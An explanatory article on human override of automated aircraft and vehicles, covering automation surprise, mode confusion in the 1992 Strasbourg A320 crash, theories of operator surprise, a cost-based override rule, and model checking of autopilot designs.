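# Human Override and Automation Surprise in Automated Transport

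## What it means to override an automated vehicle

An override is a human action that stops, replaces or cancels what an automated system is doing or commanding. Examples include a pilot disconnecting the autopilot, a driver braking while the car steers itself, and a ship's officer taking the helm back from a track-keeping computer. Until the override, each person was supervising the system, which moved the controls while they set its targets, watched the result and remained responsible for it. The word "operator" covers whoever holds that responsibility at the time, including staff who assist driverless vehicles remotely.

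Lawrence Sperry's autopilot of 1912 was a gyroscopic stabiliser that held an aircraft's heading and altitude. Later autopilots can also follow three-dimensional paths, manage engine power and land. Wang's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* follows a 1980 NASA report by Wiener and Curry in distinguishing between a passive monitor, who supervises the automation, and an active controller, who flies the aircraft. A pilot who overrides the automation moves from monitor to controller, often at a bad moment. Wang, whose company builds autonomous aircraft, says designers and airlines should ask how long a pilot takes to "warm up" after the change.

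### Modes and limits

Supervision comes in degrees. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, distinguish three forms of control in a modern airliner. The pilot can fly by hand, or let the flight management system, a computer that holds the planned route, guide the aircraft. The pilot can also select individual targets, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent, for the autopilot to reach and hold, with a separate mode for each kind of target.

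A mode is a state of the machine that determines what it does with a given input, so the same turn of a knob can command a gentle descent in one mode and a steep descent in another. Cockpit computers pass through a very large number of internal states, and King (2011), in *General Aviation Training for "Automation Surprise"*, notes that most don't immediately matter to the pilot. The system presents the important ones as modes.

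Some mode changes follow a human command, as when the pilot pulls a knob and the autopilot starts to descend. Others are automatic. As a descending aircraft nears its selected altitude, the autopilot switches from descending to levelling off, and then to holding the altitude. Protective functions cause a third group. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes one on the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. If the speed rises at least 4 knots above the limit for the current flap setting, the autopilot abandons the selected vertical speed and reverts to a different mode.

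Mode reversions can also go wrong. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* concerns crews who break off a landing after descending in vertical-speed mode. On the A300-600, A310 and A320 family, the autopilot can take up an unsuitable vertical-speed target if it reverts to that mode within 45 seconds of the crew's last adjustment. In the incident Airbus recounts, the crew had started to climb away when the aircraft began to descend, and they took over with the sidestick.

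Protective functions also set limits, which can be hard or soft. The operator cannot cross a hard limit with the normal controls. The A320's flight control computers, for instance, keep the angle between the wing and the oncoming air below 17.5 degrees, short of a stall, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. A soft limit resists or warns but gives way to extra force or a deliberate act. The A320's speed limiter, for example, holds the aircraft to 250 knots below about 10,000 feet. According to the Commission of Investigation, the captain had probably overridden it on the way into Strasbourg, since the speed reached 312 knots. At the time, no airline instruction covered how crews should treat the limiter.

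### Four kinds of disagreement

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do what the operator expected. King gives an example of each from light aircraft: a navigation mode that changes without a command, and an autopilot that flies through the altitude the pilot had set. Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode is active or what that mode does. The two often occur together, but a pilot can be confused for a long time before anything surprising happens, and a fault can surprise a pilot who knows which mode is active and what it does.

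The form an override takes depends on the kind of disagreement between the operator and the machine. The first kind arises when the machine does something the operator did not ask for. On 4 December 1991, an Air Inter captain was levelling off an A320 under autopilot when the descent rate increased from normal to 5,000 feet per minute. The captain overrode the autopilot and flattened the descent. According to the Commission of Investigation, the airline and the manufacturer investigated but found no explanation, and could only suggest windshear or the pilot's own use of the airbrakes. An operator in this situation can disconnect the automation or overpower it by force on the controls. Disconnecting also removes whatever the automation was doing correctly, while overpowering can leave it engaged and still working towards its old target. Wang asks both builders and pilots which is safer, and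 the answer varies with the design.

Some automated systems issue instructions for the pilot to carry out. A collision-avoidance system may issue a resolution advisory to climb, descend or change vertical speed, and a ground-proximity system may issue a warning to pull up. The pilot already has the controls, so overriding the system means ignoring the instruction or doing something else. Ignoring it requires no action, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the pilot chose to ignore the instruction or did not hear it.

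In a refusal, the automation does not carry out the operator's instruction because of a hard limit or an interlock, which is a device that blocks an action until some condition holds. Pushing harder on the normal control does not help, so the operator has to bypass the interlock, switch off the function behind it or cut power to the computer. All of these take time and knowledge, and cutting power may disable other things the operator needs.

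The last kind is a handover without warning. In December 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, were circling near Miami while they dealt with a landing-gear problem. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a later case study by the US aviation regulator, reports that the autopilot was inadvertently disconnected, nobody noticed, and the aircraft sank slowly into the Everglades. There was no automatic action left to cancel, and someone needed to start flying. In an automated car, a takeover request, the signal that tells the driver to resume driving, is meant to prevent this kind of unnoticed handover.

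### What makes an override usable

An operator needs more than a disconnect button to override an automated vehicle. The operator must notice that something is wrong and understand it well enough to choose an action that helps. The control must work in the machine's current state, and the action must have time to take effect. The law, the employer's rules and the machine's own limits must also allow the operator to use the control.

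An engineer can quickly test the override control on the ground. It is harder to test whether operators will notice and understand a problem, because that depends on the displays, their training and what else they are doing. As the Air Inter crash shows, a crew can lack a usable override even when the disconnect button passes every check.

### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The captain had overridden an A320 autopilot seven weeks earlier. He had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot had flown it for 61. While preparing the approach, the captain converted the 5.5 percent slope on the chart into a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. Shortly after the aircraft began its final descent, it hit a wooded mountain, La Bloss, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

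The intended rate of descent follows from the angle and the speed over the ground:

vertical speed = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

An aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses height at 0.0577 times its ground speed, 0.0577 being the tangent of the angle. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, so the aircraft should lose about 820 feet per minute at a ground speed of 140 knots and about 905 at 155 knots. The Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) gives approximately 800 for the nominal approach speed. The aircraft's actual ground speed was about 170 knots, at which a 3.3-degree descent would be about 990 feet per minute, but its descent rate stabilised at 3,300 feet per minute.

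On the A320's autopilot panel, one knob and one window served two modes, flight path angle and vertical speed, and a push-button in the middle of the panel switched between them. In vertical-speed mode the window showed hundreds of feet per minute, without the last two zeros, so the same two digits could represent either an angle or a vertical speed.

| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
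|---|---|---|
| Window | −3.3 | −33 |
| Meaning | 3.3 degrees down | 3,300 feet per minute down |
| One click of the knob | 0.1 degree | 100 feet per minute |
| Descent rate at 170 knots | about 990 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Descent angle at 170 knots | 3.3 degrees | about 11 degrees |

Apart from the decimal point, the only difference in the window was a small label, "FPA" or "VS", about a third the height of the digits. The active mode also appeared at the top of each pilot's main flight display, with a box around it for ten seconds after a change. The selected value did not appear there, so a pilot had to check it in the ambiguous window. Johnson and Pritchett point out that the captain's head-up display, a glass screen in his forward view, showed no autopilot modes.

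The flight recorders had not stored which of the two modes the crew used, so investigators simulated the last minutes in each mode and compared the results with the recorded motion. In flight path angle mode, even the steepest setting the panel accepted, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute. The vertical-speed simulation fitted better and also reproduced the moment when the autopilot began to ease the aircraft into its steady descent. These results are strong evidence that the crew used vertical-speed mode.

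The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) gives two "quite probable" explanations for how "33" got into the window, but states that the reason for the high rate could not be established with any certainty. In the first, the crew believed they were in flight path angle mode, but had forgotten to switch or had pressed the wrong button. An identical button beside the knob displayed altitude in metres. In the second, the captain knew he was in vertical-speed mode and mechanically dialled the number from his briefing. Only the first is mode confusion in the strict sense. The Commission did not rule out a panel malfunction but considered it very improbable. Eight months after the crash, a faulty panel on another Air Inter aircraft corrupted selected values three times.

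The override seems to have failed because the pilots did not recognise that they needed it. The available evidence indicates that the controls worked, and nothing forbade the captain to use them. The pilots also had some time, since 58 seconds passed between the start of the descent and the impact, and the aircraft was still above its proper slope for the first 26. The vertical-speed indicator should have turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. With 28 seconds left, the captain saw the airspeed rising and extended the airbrakes, which treated a symptom but did not change the commanded descent rate. Twelve seconds later he remarked that they would have to watch that the aircraft did not descend. Both pilots were busy lining it up with the runway. Neither touched the sidestick, and the autopilot stayed engaged until at least the last second. The event meets the definition of an automation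 surprise, although nothing on the voice recording suggests that either pilot felt surprised.

The Air Inter crew was inexperienced and skipped several required height checks, and the Commission counted those omissions among the causes. But Johnson and Pritchett cite two earlier approaches, at Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990, on which crews also meant to fly a three-degree slope and got a vertical speed instead. At Gatwick, a ground-proximity warning prompted the pilot to abandon the approach. The Air Inter aircraft had no such system. French rules did not require one, and according to the FAA, nuisance alarms in trials of early versions had put the airline off.

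Johnson and Pritchett then staged the error in a simulator with 12 airline pilots, none of whom had flown the A320. Two acted in time, six took over too low to have cleared the terrain at Strasbourg, and four flew into the ground. All 12 were uneasy about the growing speed and descent rate, but only one recognized that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. The other pilots who intervened took manual control and planned to look for the cause later. So an operator does not need to diagnose a fault to override the automation, only to recognize that the present path is dangerous, though most of these pilots recognized that too late.

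The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) called for the panel window to show an unambiguous number and for the main flight display to show the selected value. Airbus changed the window, and in vertical-speed mode the same selection now appears as "−3300".

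## Theories of why operators are surprised and when they should override

Airbus's new window removed an ambiguity from one panel but left two questions open: why trained people so often notice a machine's mistake late, and how they should choose between the machine's output and their own judgement once they notice. Research on industrial process plants gave an early answer to the first question.

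### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often gets little support for them. Most involve watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

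Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator moves the process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring may handle the plant like a novice. That operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than normal running.

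The operator must also work out what has happened. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that this kind of knowledge develops only through practice with feedback. She worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current condition. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

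Monitoring an automated system is no easier, since laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The company also installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

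The most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to intervene. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice in a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies.

Bainbridge supports the argument with scattered studies, and some of its steps apply to transport better than others. The vigilance experiments used displays on which almost nothing happened, whereas the Air Inter pilots near Strasbourg were busy lining up with a runway. Both pilots were also new to the A320, so they had not lost their skill on it through years of monitoring its automation. Bainbridge explains why a takeover may go badly, but a busy crew can also fail to notice that it needs to take over.

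### Surprise as a failure of coordination

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described automation surprises in 1997. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, restate that account with evidence from simulators, surveys and incident reports. They argue that the potential for surprise is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model (their working understanding of how the machine behaves) has gaps, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

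A surprise builds up in stages. First, a wrong input or an automatic mode change means the aircraft's settings no longer match what the crew expects. The displays may show the change, but crews generally discover the mismatch only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started descending or through an altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have too little time to recover. At Strasbourg the crew's own selection was probably the trigger, so the automation did not act uninstructed. The ambiguous window did give weak feedback, however, so an accident can happen without all three conditions being present.

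When something goes wrong, a crew also has to gather and share more information, so an awkward interface takes the most effort to use when the crew can least spare it. Experienced crews usually cope, partly by limiting which automatic functions they use. Woods and Sarter paraphrase a comment from training managers: "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off."

Some designers responded to such evidence by pointing out that the aircraft had performed as designed and that pilots had misused it. Woods and Sarter reject both human error and excessive automation as diagnoses, because each treats the person and the machine as separate components, one of which must have failed. They would repair the coordination between the two. According to *How to make automated systems team players*, this requires that users be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect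 it fluently.

This account risks being circular. If investigators infer weak feedback from a crew's surprise, they cannot then use weak feedback to explain that surprise. The account is testable only if someone assesses the display and the pilots' knowledge beforehand and predicts where surprises will occur.

### Complacency or sensemaking

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey emphasise the operator's attention more. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) summarises their model and compares it with a rival. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, the operator's trust grows as long as nothing contradicts it, and the operator checks less and less. Attention narrows and the operator loses track of the situation. The standard for judging this behaviour is how an ideal operator would divide attention. The model covers both complacency (insufficient checking) and automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco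 and Kinoshita define in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. People with the weak form follow the machine without checking readily available contrary evidence, while those with the strong form know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A more prominent display may help a pilot who did not look at the evidence, but it will do little for one who looked and assumed the computer was right.

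Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) present the rival model in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*. They interviewed 20 airline pilots and analysed 48 surprises. In their model, a pilot understands a situation through a frame, a set of expectations drawn from experience that guides what the pilot looks for and how the pilot interprets it. When an observation does not fit the frame, the pilot may explain it away, extend the frame to cover it, compare several explanations or switch to a new frame. One crew decided that a fuel leak explained what they saw and did not explore other causes.

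Another crew dismissed a warning as a system fault, but more faults appeared and the pilots could not find an explanation that covered them all. When the aircraft left its intended path, they stopped looking for an explanation and flew by hand. Rankin and colleagues added this step, abandoning the search for an explanatory frame, to an existing theory of sensemaking. The override put the pilots back in a situation they understood, although they still didn't know what was wrong with the aircraft or what else it might affect.

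*Models of Automation Surprise* derives different predictions from the two models:

| | Complacency and automation bias | Sensemaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after a surprise | Even one contradiction may reduce it considerably | It need not fall, because the pilot can revise the frame |
| Discovery | An alarm or a colleague is important | The pilot notices when the mismatch becomes large |
| Main cause | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Too little knowledge of the automation in the current context |

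Airline pilots' answers to a survey in the same paper fitted the sensemaking model better. But the discovery test is less decisive than it looks, because a complacent pilot can still be the first to notice, late, that an aircraft has missed its altitude. The two models are also largely compatible, since overtrust can explain why a pilot wasn't looking and framing can explain how the pilot then interpreted the evidence. Rankin and colleagues treat their interviews as approximate recollections, useful for forming hypotheses.

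### Startle and surprise

A pilot may be startled, surprised or both. Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, such as a loud bang or a lurch of the aircraft. Muscles tense and the heart rate rises. A fuller stress reaction follows if the threat is real. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, put the first reflex in the facial muscles at about 14 milliseconds after the stimulus, which is too soon for deliberate judgement.

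Surprise is a response to a mismatch between what a person expected and what they perceived, and it lasts longer when they have to revise their expectations. Something that fails to happen can surprise people but cannot startle them. A subtle automation fault can also puzzle a crew without startling them, while a loud noise can startle even a person who has been warned about it. Writers on aviation often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably. Even the FAA's definition of startle, which Diarra and colleagues quote, requires an event that violates the pilot's expectations.

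When overriding automation, a startled pilot may pull or push before thinking, while a surprised pilot may keep correcting for a situation that does not exist. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, combine the two reactions in one model and trace many errors to a frame that the pilot has not adapted to the situation. Stress makes adapting harder. Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, hypothesizes that it does so by drawing attention to whatever is most conspicuous and by occupying working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Landman attributes the confusion itself to the mismatched frame, which can mislead even a calm pilot.

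### A rule for overriding

None of these theories tells an operator whom to believe. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a method for a related choice, whether a designer should give the task of detecting failures to a person or to a machine. The designer estimates how often each would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, how often failures occur, and what each outcome costs. In its simplest form, counting only the costs of errors, the calculation for each candidate is:

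expected cost = P(failure) × P(miss) × cost of a miss + P(no failure) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

The candidate with the lower expected cost gets the task. The same reasoning yields a rule for an operator who disagrees with a machine. Let p be the probability that the machine is wrong, given the disagreement. If the operator goes along with the machine, the expected cost is p times the cost of obeying a wrong machine. If the operator overrides, it is (1 − p) times the cost of overriding a right one. Each cost is the extra harm compared with the better choice, so a correct decision costs nothing. The operator should override when:

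p × cost of obeying a wrong machine > (1 − p) × cost of overriding a right machine

"Wrong" here means that following the machine would turn out worse than the operator's alternative, even if nothing has malfunctioned. The autopilot near Strasbourg held the selected descent rate accurately, so a count of equipment faults would not have included the error. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes a similar danger in automation that cannot detect whether its model matches the world, and so takes actions that would be appropriate if the model were true. Equipment reliability figures can therefore make p look smaller than it is.

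Suppose, purely for illustration, that a machine is wrong once in 1,000 situations and a human misreads the situation once in 100. Suppose too that their errors are independent, and that they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. In 100,000 situations, the machine is wrong and the human right 99 times, and the machine is right and the human wrong 999 times. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the share of disagreements in which the machine is at fault:

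p = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.00099 / 0.01098 ≈ 9%

A person who is right 99 times in 100 is still the one at fault in about ten of every eleven disagreements, because the machine errs much less often. If following a wrong machine and overriding a right one do equal harm, the operator should defer. Since the machine is wrong in only about 9 percent of disagreements, overriding makes sense only if following a wrong machine would do more than about ten times as much harm as overriding a right one.

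### How the answer changes

In transport, wrongly trusting automation and wrongly overriding it are seldom equally harmful. Suppose that losing an aircraft is 10,000 times worse than an unnecessary climb. A pilot who receives a warning to pull up should obey unless the chance that the warning is false exceeds 99.99 percent. If an autopilot is descending and the pilot suspects high ground below, trusting the automation becomes the worse mistake, and a 0.01 percent chance that the autopilot is wrong justifies taking over and climbing. In both cases the pilot should climb even if the aircraft is probably safe, which means obeying the warning but overriding the autopilot. This simple version leaves out the risks of the climb itself and the effect of repeated false warnings, which can lead crews to ignore a system or an airline to do without it, as Air Inter did.

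The probabilities also depend on the circumstances:

| Situation (illustrative) | Machine wrong | Human misreads | p | Override if obeying a wrong machine costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% | 10 times as much as overriding a right one |
| Operator in a hurry | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.9% | 111 times as much |
| Operator has checked another instrument | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | the same amount |
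| Machine outside the conditions it was built for | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 92% | one-eleventh as much |

Time pressure makes the operator's own reading less reliable and an override less likely to work. If a correct override has only a 50 percent chance of taking effect in time, its expected benefit halves, and the cost ratio needed in the starting case rises from about 10 to about 20. The loss of manual skill that Bainbridge describes also makes an override less likely to work. A quick check of another instrument can raise p from 9 to 50 percent if it confirms the reading, but the check uses up some of the time the override needs.

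Such a check is valuable only if the second instrument has a separate source of information. Suppose half the machine's errors come from a faulty sensor that also feeds the operator's display and misleads the operator in the same way. Those errors produce no disagreement, so the rule cannot help with them, and p falls from 9 to about 4.7 percent. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because the machine and the human are wrong together about once in 2,000 situations, compared with about once in 100,000 if their errors were independent.

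### Deciding in seconds

An operator in an emergency doesn't know these numbers. Operators of machines that rarely fail have little experience from which to estimate the failure rate, and they need the rate for present conditions. They also have to estimate the chance that they have misread the situation, when startle or a mistaken frame may have made a misreading more likely. But they can often judge which mistake would be worse, and that may be enough to decide when one would be far worse than the other, as is the case near the ground.

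The pilots whom Rankin and colleagues interviewed gave conflicting advice. Some thought a pilot who is confused about the automation should take manual control. Several also said it is often better to let the automation handle a sudden disturbance, and one guideline was to "sit on your hands" and assess the situation first. Either advice can be right under the rule, depending on how much harm a wrong choice would do and how likely the machine is to be wrong. Investigators have also praised one crew's manual flying after a system fault but listed another crew's manual response to wake turbulence as a possible contributor to an incident.

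An airline can get round the problem by deciding in advance which warnings its pilots must obey at once, and having them practise until they respond without deliberating. Bainbridge thought that such drills could gain time in moderately fast failures, provided that the designers understood every category of failure well enough to cover it. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted the system itself to respond automatically and reliably. If engineers could not make it do so and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

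Automatic responses conflict with the common design principle that the human must have final authority over the automation. In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that whether this principle is correct depends on the context, because human abilities are limited. They make a case for cars that sometimes take authority from the driver. Such a car has to interpret both the traffic and the driver's behaviour, and if it misinterprets either, it may take control from a driver who was right.

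## Checking a design for mode confusion before it is built

Formal analysis is a way to look for the gaps in an operator's mental model that Woods and Sarter link to surprises. An analyst describes how the machine behaves and how its operator believes it behaves, and a computer searches for a sequence of events after which the two descriptions conflict. This does not require a built machine or a pilot in a simulator.

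### Comparing two state machines

Both descriptions take the form of a state machine, which is a list of the states something can be in and a rule giving the next state after each event. A desk lamp has two states, on and off, and one event, pressing the switch. An autopilot has many more states, and some of its events come from the flight itself, such as reaching a selected altitude.

The operator's model has fewer states than the machine, as it should, because nobody could fly with every internal detail in mind. The simplification does harm only if it leads the operator to expect something the machine will not do. To check for this, the computer starts the operator's model and a model of the machine in matching states, applies the same event to each and checks that the resulting states still correspond. It repeats this for every possible event from every combination of states it reaches,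 until it finds no new combinations. If the models diverge, the computer prints the sequence of events that led there so an engineer can follow it by hand.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method of this kind around 2000 and tried it on an airliner's autopilot. In their method, the analyst also specifies the operator's task, because the task determines which differences between machine states matter. A pilot needs to know whether the aircraft will level off, but not which of two computers is calculating the path. The comparison can then expose cases in which the operator predicts the wrong mode, believes that an available action is unavailable, expects an action to work when the machine does not respond to it, or encounters a transition missing from the mental model.

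Even an operator who fully understands a machine sometimes cannot predict what it will do, because the cockpit does not show which state it is in. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, find such a case in the trim system of the aircraft that crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. An electric motor can push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. If the autopilot is driving the motor, pulling back on the control column stops it, because a switch under the cockpit floor cuts the motor when the column moves against the trim. The design disables that switch when a function called MCAS is driving the motor, so the same pull does not stop the trim. A pilot who cannot tell which function is driving the motor cannot predict what pulling back will do. Barshi and colleagues diagrammed the design after both crashes,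 and they argue that such a diagram would have shown its engineers the problem.

### A missed altitude on the MD-88

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) works through a complete example of model checking, the exhaustive search described above, using an event that the NASA researcher Everett Palmer had reported. Twenty-two airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and one crew had to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot panel, which armed a function called altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet he switched to a mode that holds airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level off, and a tenth of a second after that the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft climbed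 through 5,000 feet at that rate. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude-hold button. The aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet.

In fact capture had armed, and the captain had cancelled it. While capture is armed, the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude even if the pilot changes the way it climbs. Near that altitude, the autopilot disarms capture and enters a levelling mode, which takes over the job of stopping the climb by flying a smooth curve to the target. If the pilot then selects vertical speed, the autopilot leaves the levelling mode with capture still disarmed, and the climb has no upper limit.

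A tenth of a second is too short to read a display, so the captain's hand was presumably already moving. The aircraft then had about 900 feet to go, or roughly 15 seconds at the new rate. According to Rushby, the only sign of the danger was a blank window that had previously shown "ALT".

Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables. One is the pitch mode, which can be vertical speed, airspeed, levelling or altitude hold, and the other is whether capture is armed. The pilot's model has a single variable, whether capture is on. In that model, capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot switches it off, and the levelling mode does not appear at all. The two descriptions agree as long as this holds:

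capture is on in the pilot's model exactly when the autopilot has capture armed or is in levelling mode

The computer found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a desktop machine of the time:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Capture on in pilot's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling | No | Yes | Yes |
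| Pilot adjusts vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

The model contains no altitudes, speeds or climb rates. "Nears the altitude" and "reaches the altitude" are events that can happen at any time, even in an order that no aircraft could fly. The search therefore covers impossible sequences as well as all the possible ones, so if it finds no mismatch, no possible sequence contains one. It may also find a mismatch in an impossible sequence, and the analyst removes such false alarms by adding detail to the model.

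### Repairs that created new mismatches

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had examined the autopilot's logic by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft is holding the selected altitude, so that adjusting the vertical speed no longer cancels it. Rushby ran the search on the repaired design and found a new mismatch. If the pilot pressed altitude hold on the way up, the autopilot now disarmed capture, but in the pilot's model it stayed on. Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold only suspends capture. In the next search, Rushby found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling would believe capture was off, although the aircraft was still levelling. For simplicity, Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in levelling mode.

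That version passed. The computer ran 41 trials, testing five events in all seven reachable states and the capture button in the six where it still works.

The last repair, an interlock, makes the autopilot harder to override even though the pilot's model of it stays correct, and the search does not measure this difficulty. Suppose the pilot has to climb on through the selected altitude, perhaps to avoid another aircraft. The capture button does nothing during levelling, and selecting vertical speed leaves capture armed, so the autopilot can go straight back to levelling unless the pilot switches capture off first. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might need extra logic to stop the autopilot flipping between modes.

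Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that, at arbitrary moments, reverses the pilot's belief about capture. The search then found many errors. Adding a light that showed whether capture was armed, and having the pilot check it before each action, removed the errors, at least those that followed the pilot's own actions. Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency gives little reason to expect that a real pilot would always check the light.

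The A320 panel at Strasbourg might also have passed this kind of check if the pilot in the model always read the small mode label in the window, but not if the pilot read only the digits. The analyst chooses which pilot to model before the search begins, and only tests on people can show which is more realistic.

### Whose model, and how often?

Rushby answers this difficulty by saying that the method is meant to find error-prone designs, not to describe any particular pilot. If a design contradicts a belief that a trained pilot could easily hold, the engineers should look at it again. That seems right for finding faults, but a search that finds none is less reassuring, because pilots may hold a different mental model from the one checked.

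Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked airline pilots to explain an event similar to the MD-88 one. A controller changes the assigned altitude just as the autopilot starts to capture the old one. The pilot enters the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing and does not level off. Of 89 pilots, 44 gave only acceptable explanations, 37 gave no acceptable ones, and 8 gave a mixture. Across the five events in the study, neither rank nor flying hours predicted who would do well. One assumed mental model clearly cannot represent all these pilots. However, the study used a questionnaire, and some pilots may operate the system correctly without being able to say why it works. The scenarios also did not always match the aircraft the pilots flew.

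The search also gives no probabilities to distinguish a sequence that happens on every flight from one that happens once in a career, so an airline cannot use it to decide which fault to fix first. Incident reports help only a little. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, identified 234 surprises in reports from airline crews in 2012, including 10 unexpected mode changes and 33 altitude deviations. Nobody can turn those counts into rates without knowing how many flights took place and how many surprises went unreported.

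The reports do point to a gap in the MD-88 model, which includes the pilot and the autopilot but not the air traffic controller. Pilots' errors in operating the automation set off 140 of the surprises, and in 73 of those cases the pilots were trying to follow a controller's instruction. Rushby suggests adding the controller as another operator with a separate mental model, which would make the search larger.

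### From seven states to a real autopilot

Rushby's models had between 7 and 14 states, and he did not know whether they matched the real MD-88 autopilot. Describing the machine and deciding what to leave out was a bigger obstacle than computer time, since engineers who checked computer hardware already routinely searched tens of millions of states. Quantities such as speed and altitude can take infinitely many values, so the analyst has to replace them with a few categories, and a careless choice of categories can hide the fault.

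Language models can now do some of the work of writing formal models for a checker. *PAT-Agent* (2025) presents a system that turns plain-language descriptions into these models, then repairs them using the errors and counterexamples the checker returns. The repair loop matters because even the strongest language model, working alone, produced models that failed to compile in 25 percent of cases. The loop stops when the formal model satisfies every requirement the user has specified. An engineer still has to confirm that the model describes the actual machine, because repairs can make a model pass by removing a fault that the machine still has.

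It is harder to judge how well the method works before anyone has been surprised. Campos and Harrison (2001) point out that the early aviation analyses were retrospective and drew on experience from flight simulations. Rushby knew about the missed altitude before he searched for it. The altitude-hold problem in the repaired design is better evidence, because Leveson and Palmer had not reported it from their manual examination. Finding it was a success for the method, but the model was very small and no manufacturer had built the design.

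### Learned drivers and learned machines

An analyst can extract a model of human behavior from a simulation instead of assuming one. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, began with a simulated driver built on ACT-R, a psychological model of how people perceive, decide and act. The driver follows another car in a single lane and chooses an acceleration based on the headway, which is the gap between the cars divided by the driver's speed. A learning algorithm fed the driver sequences of four headway levels, recorded the responses and built a state machine that reproduced them. The state machine has 13 states, each with a response to all four levels, for a total of 52 transitions.

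Hajnorouzi and colleagues then modeled shared control as a game and used software to find a strategy for the automation that keeps the car behind the lead car, whatever the two drivers do and whatever errors the sensors make. The strategy has three modes. The car accepts the driver's choice when the gap is safe, issues a hint when the risk is low, and brakes by itself when the headway or the time to a collision becomes too short.

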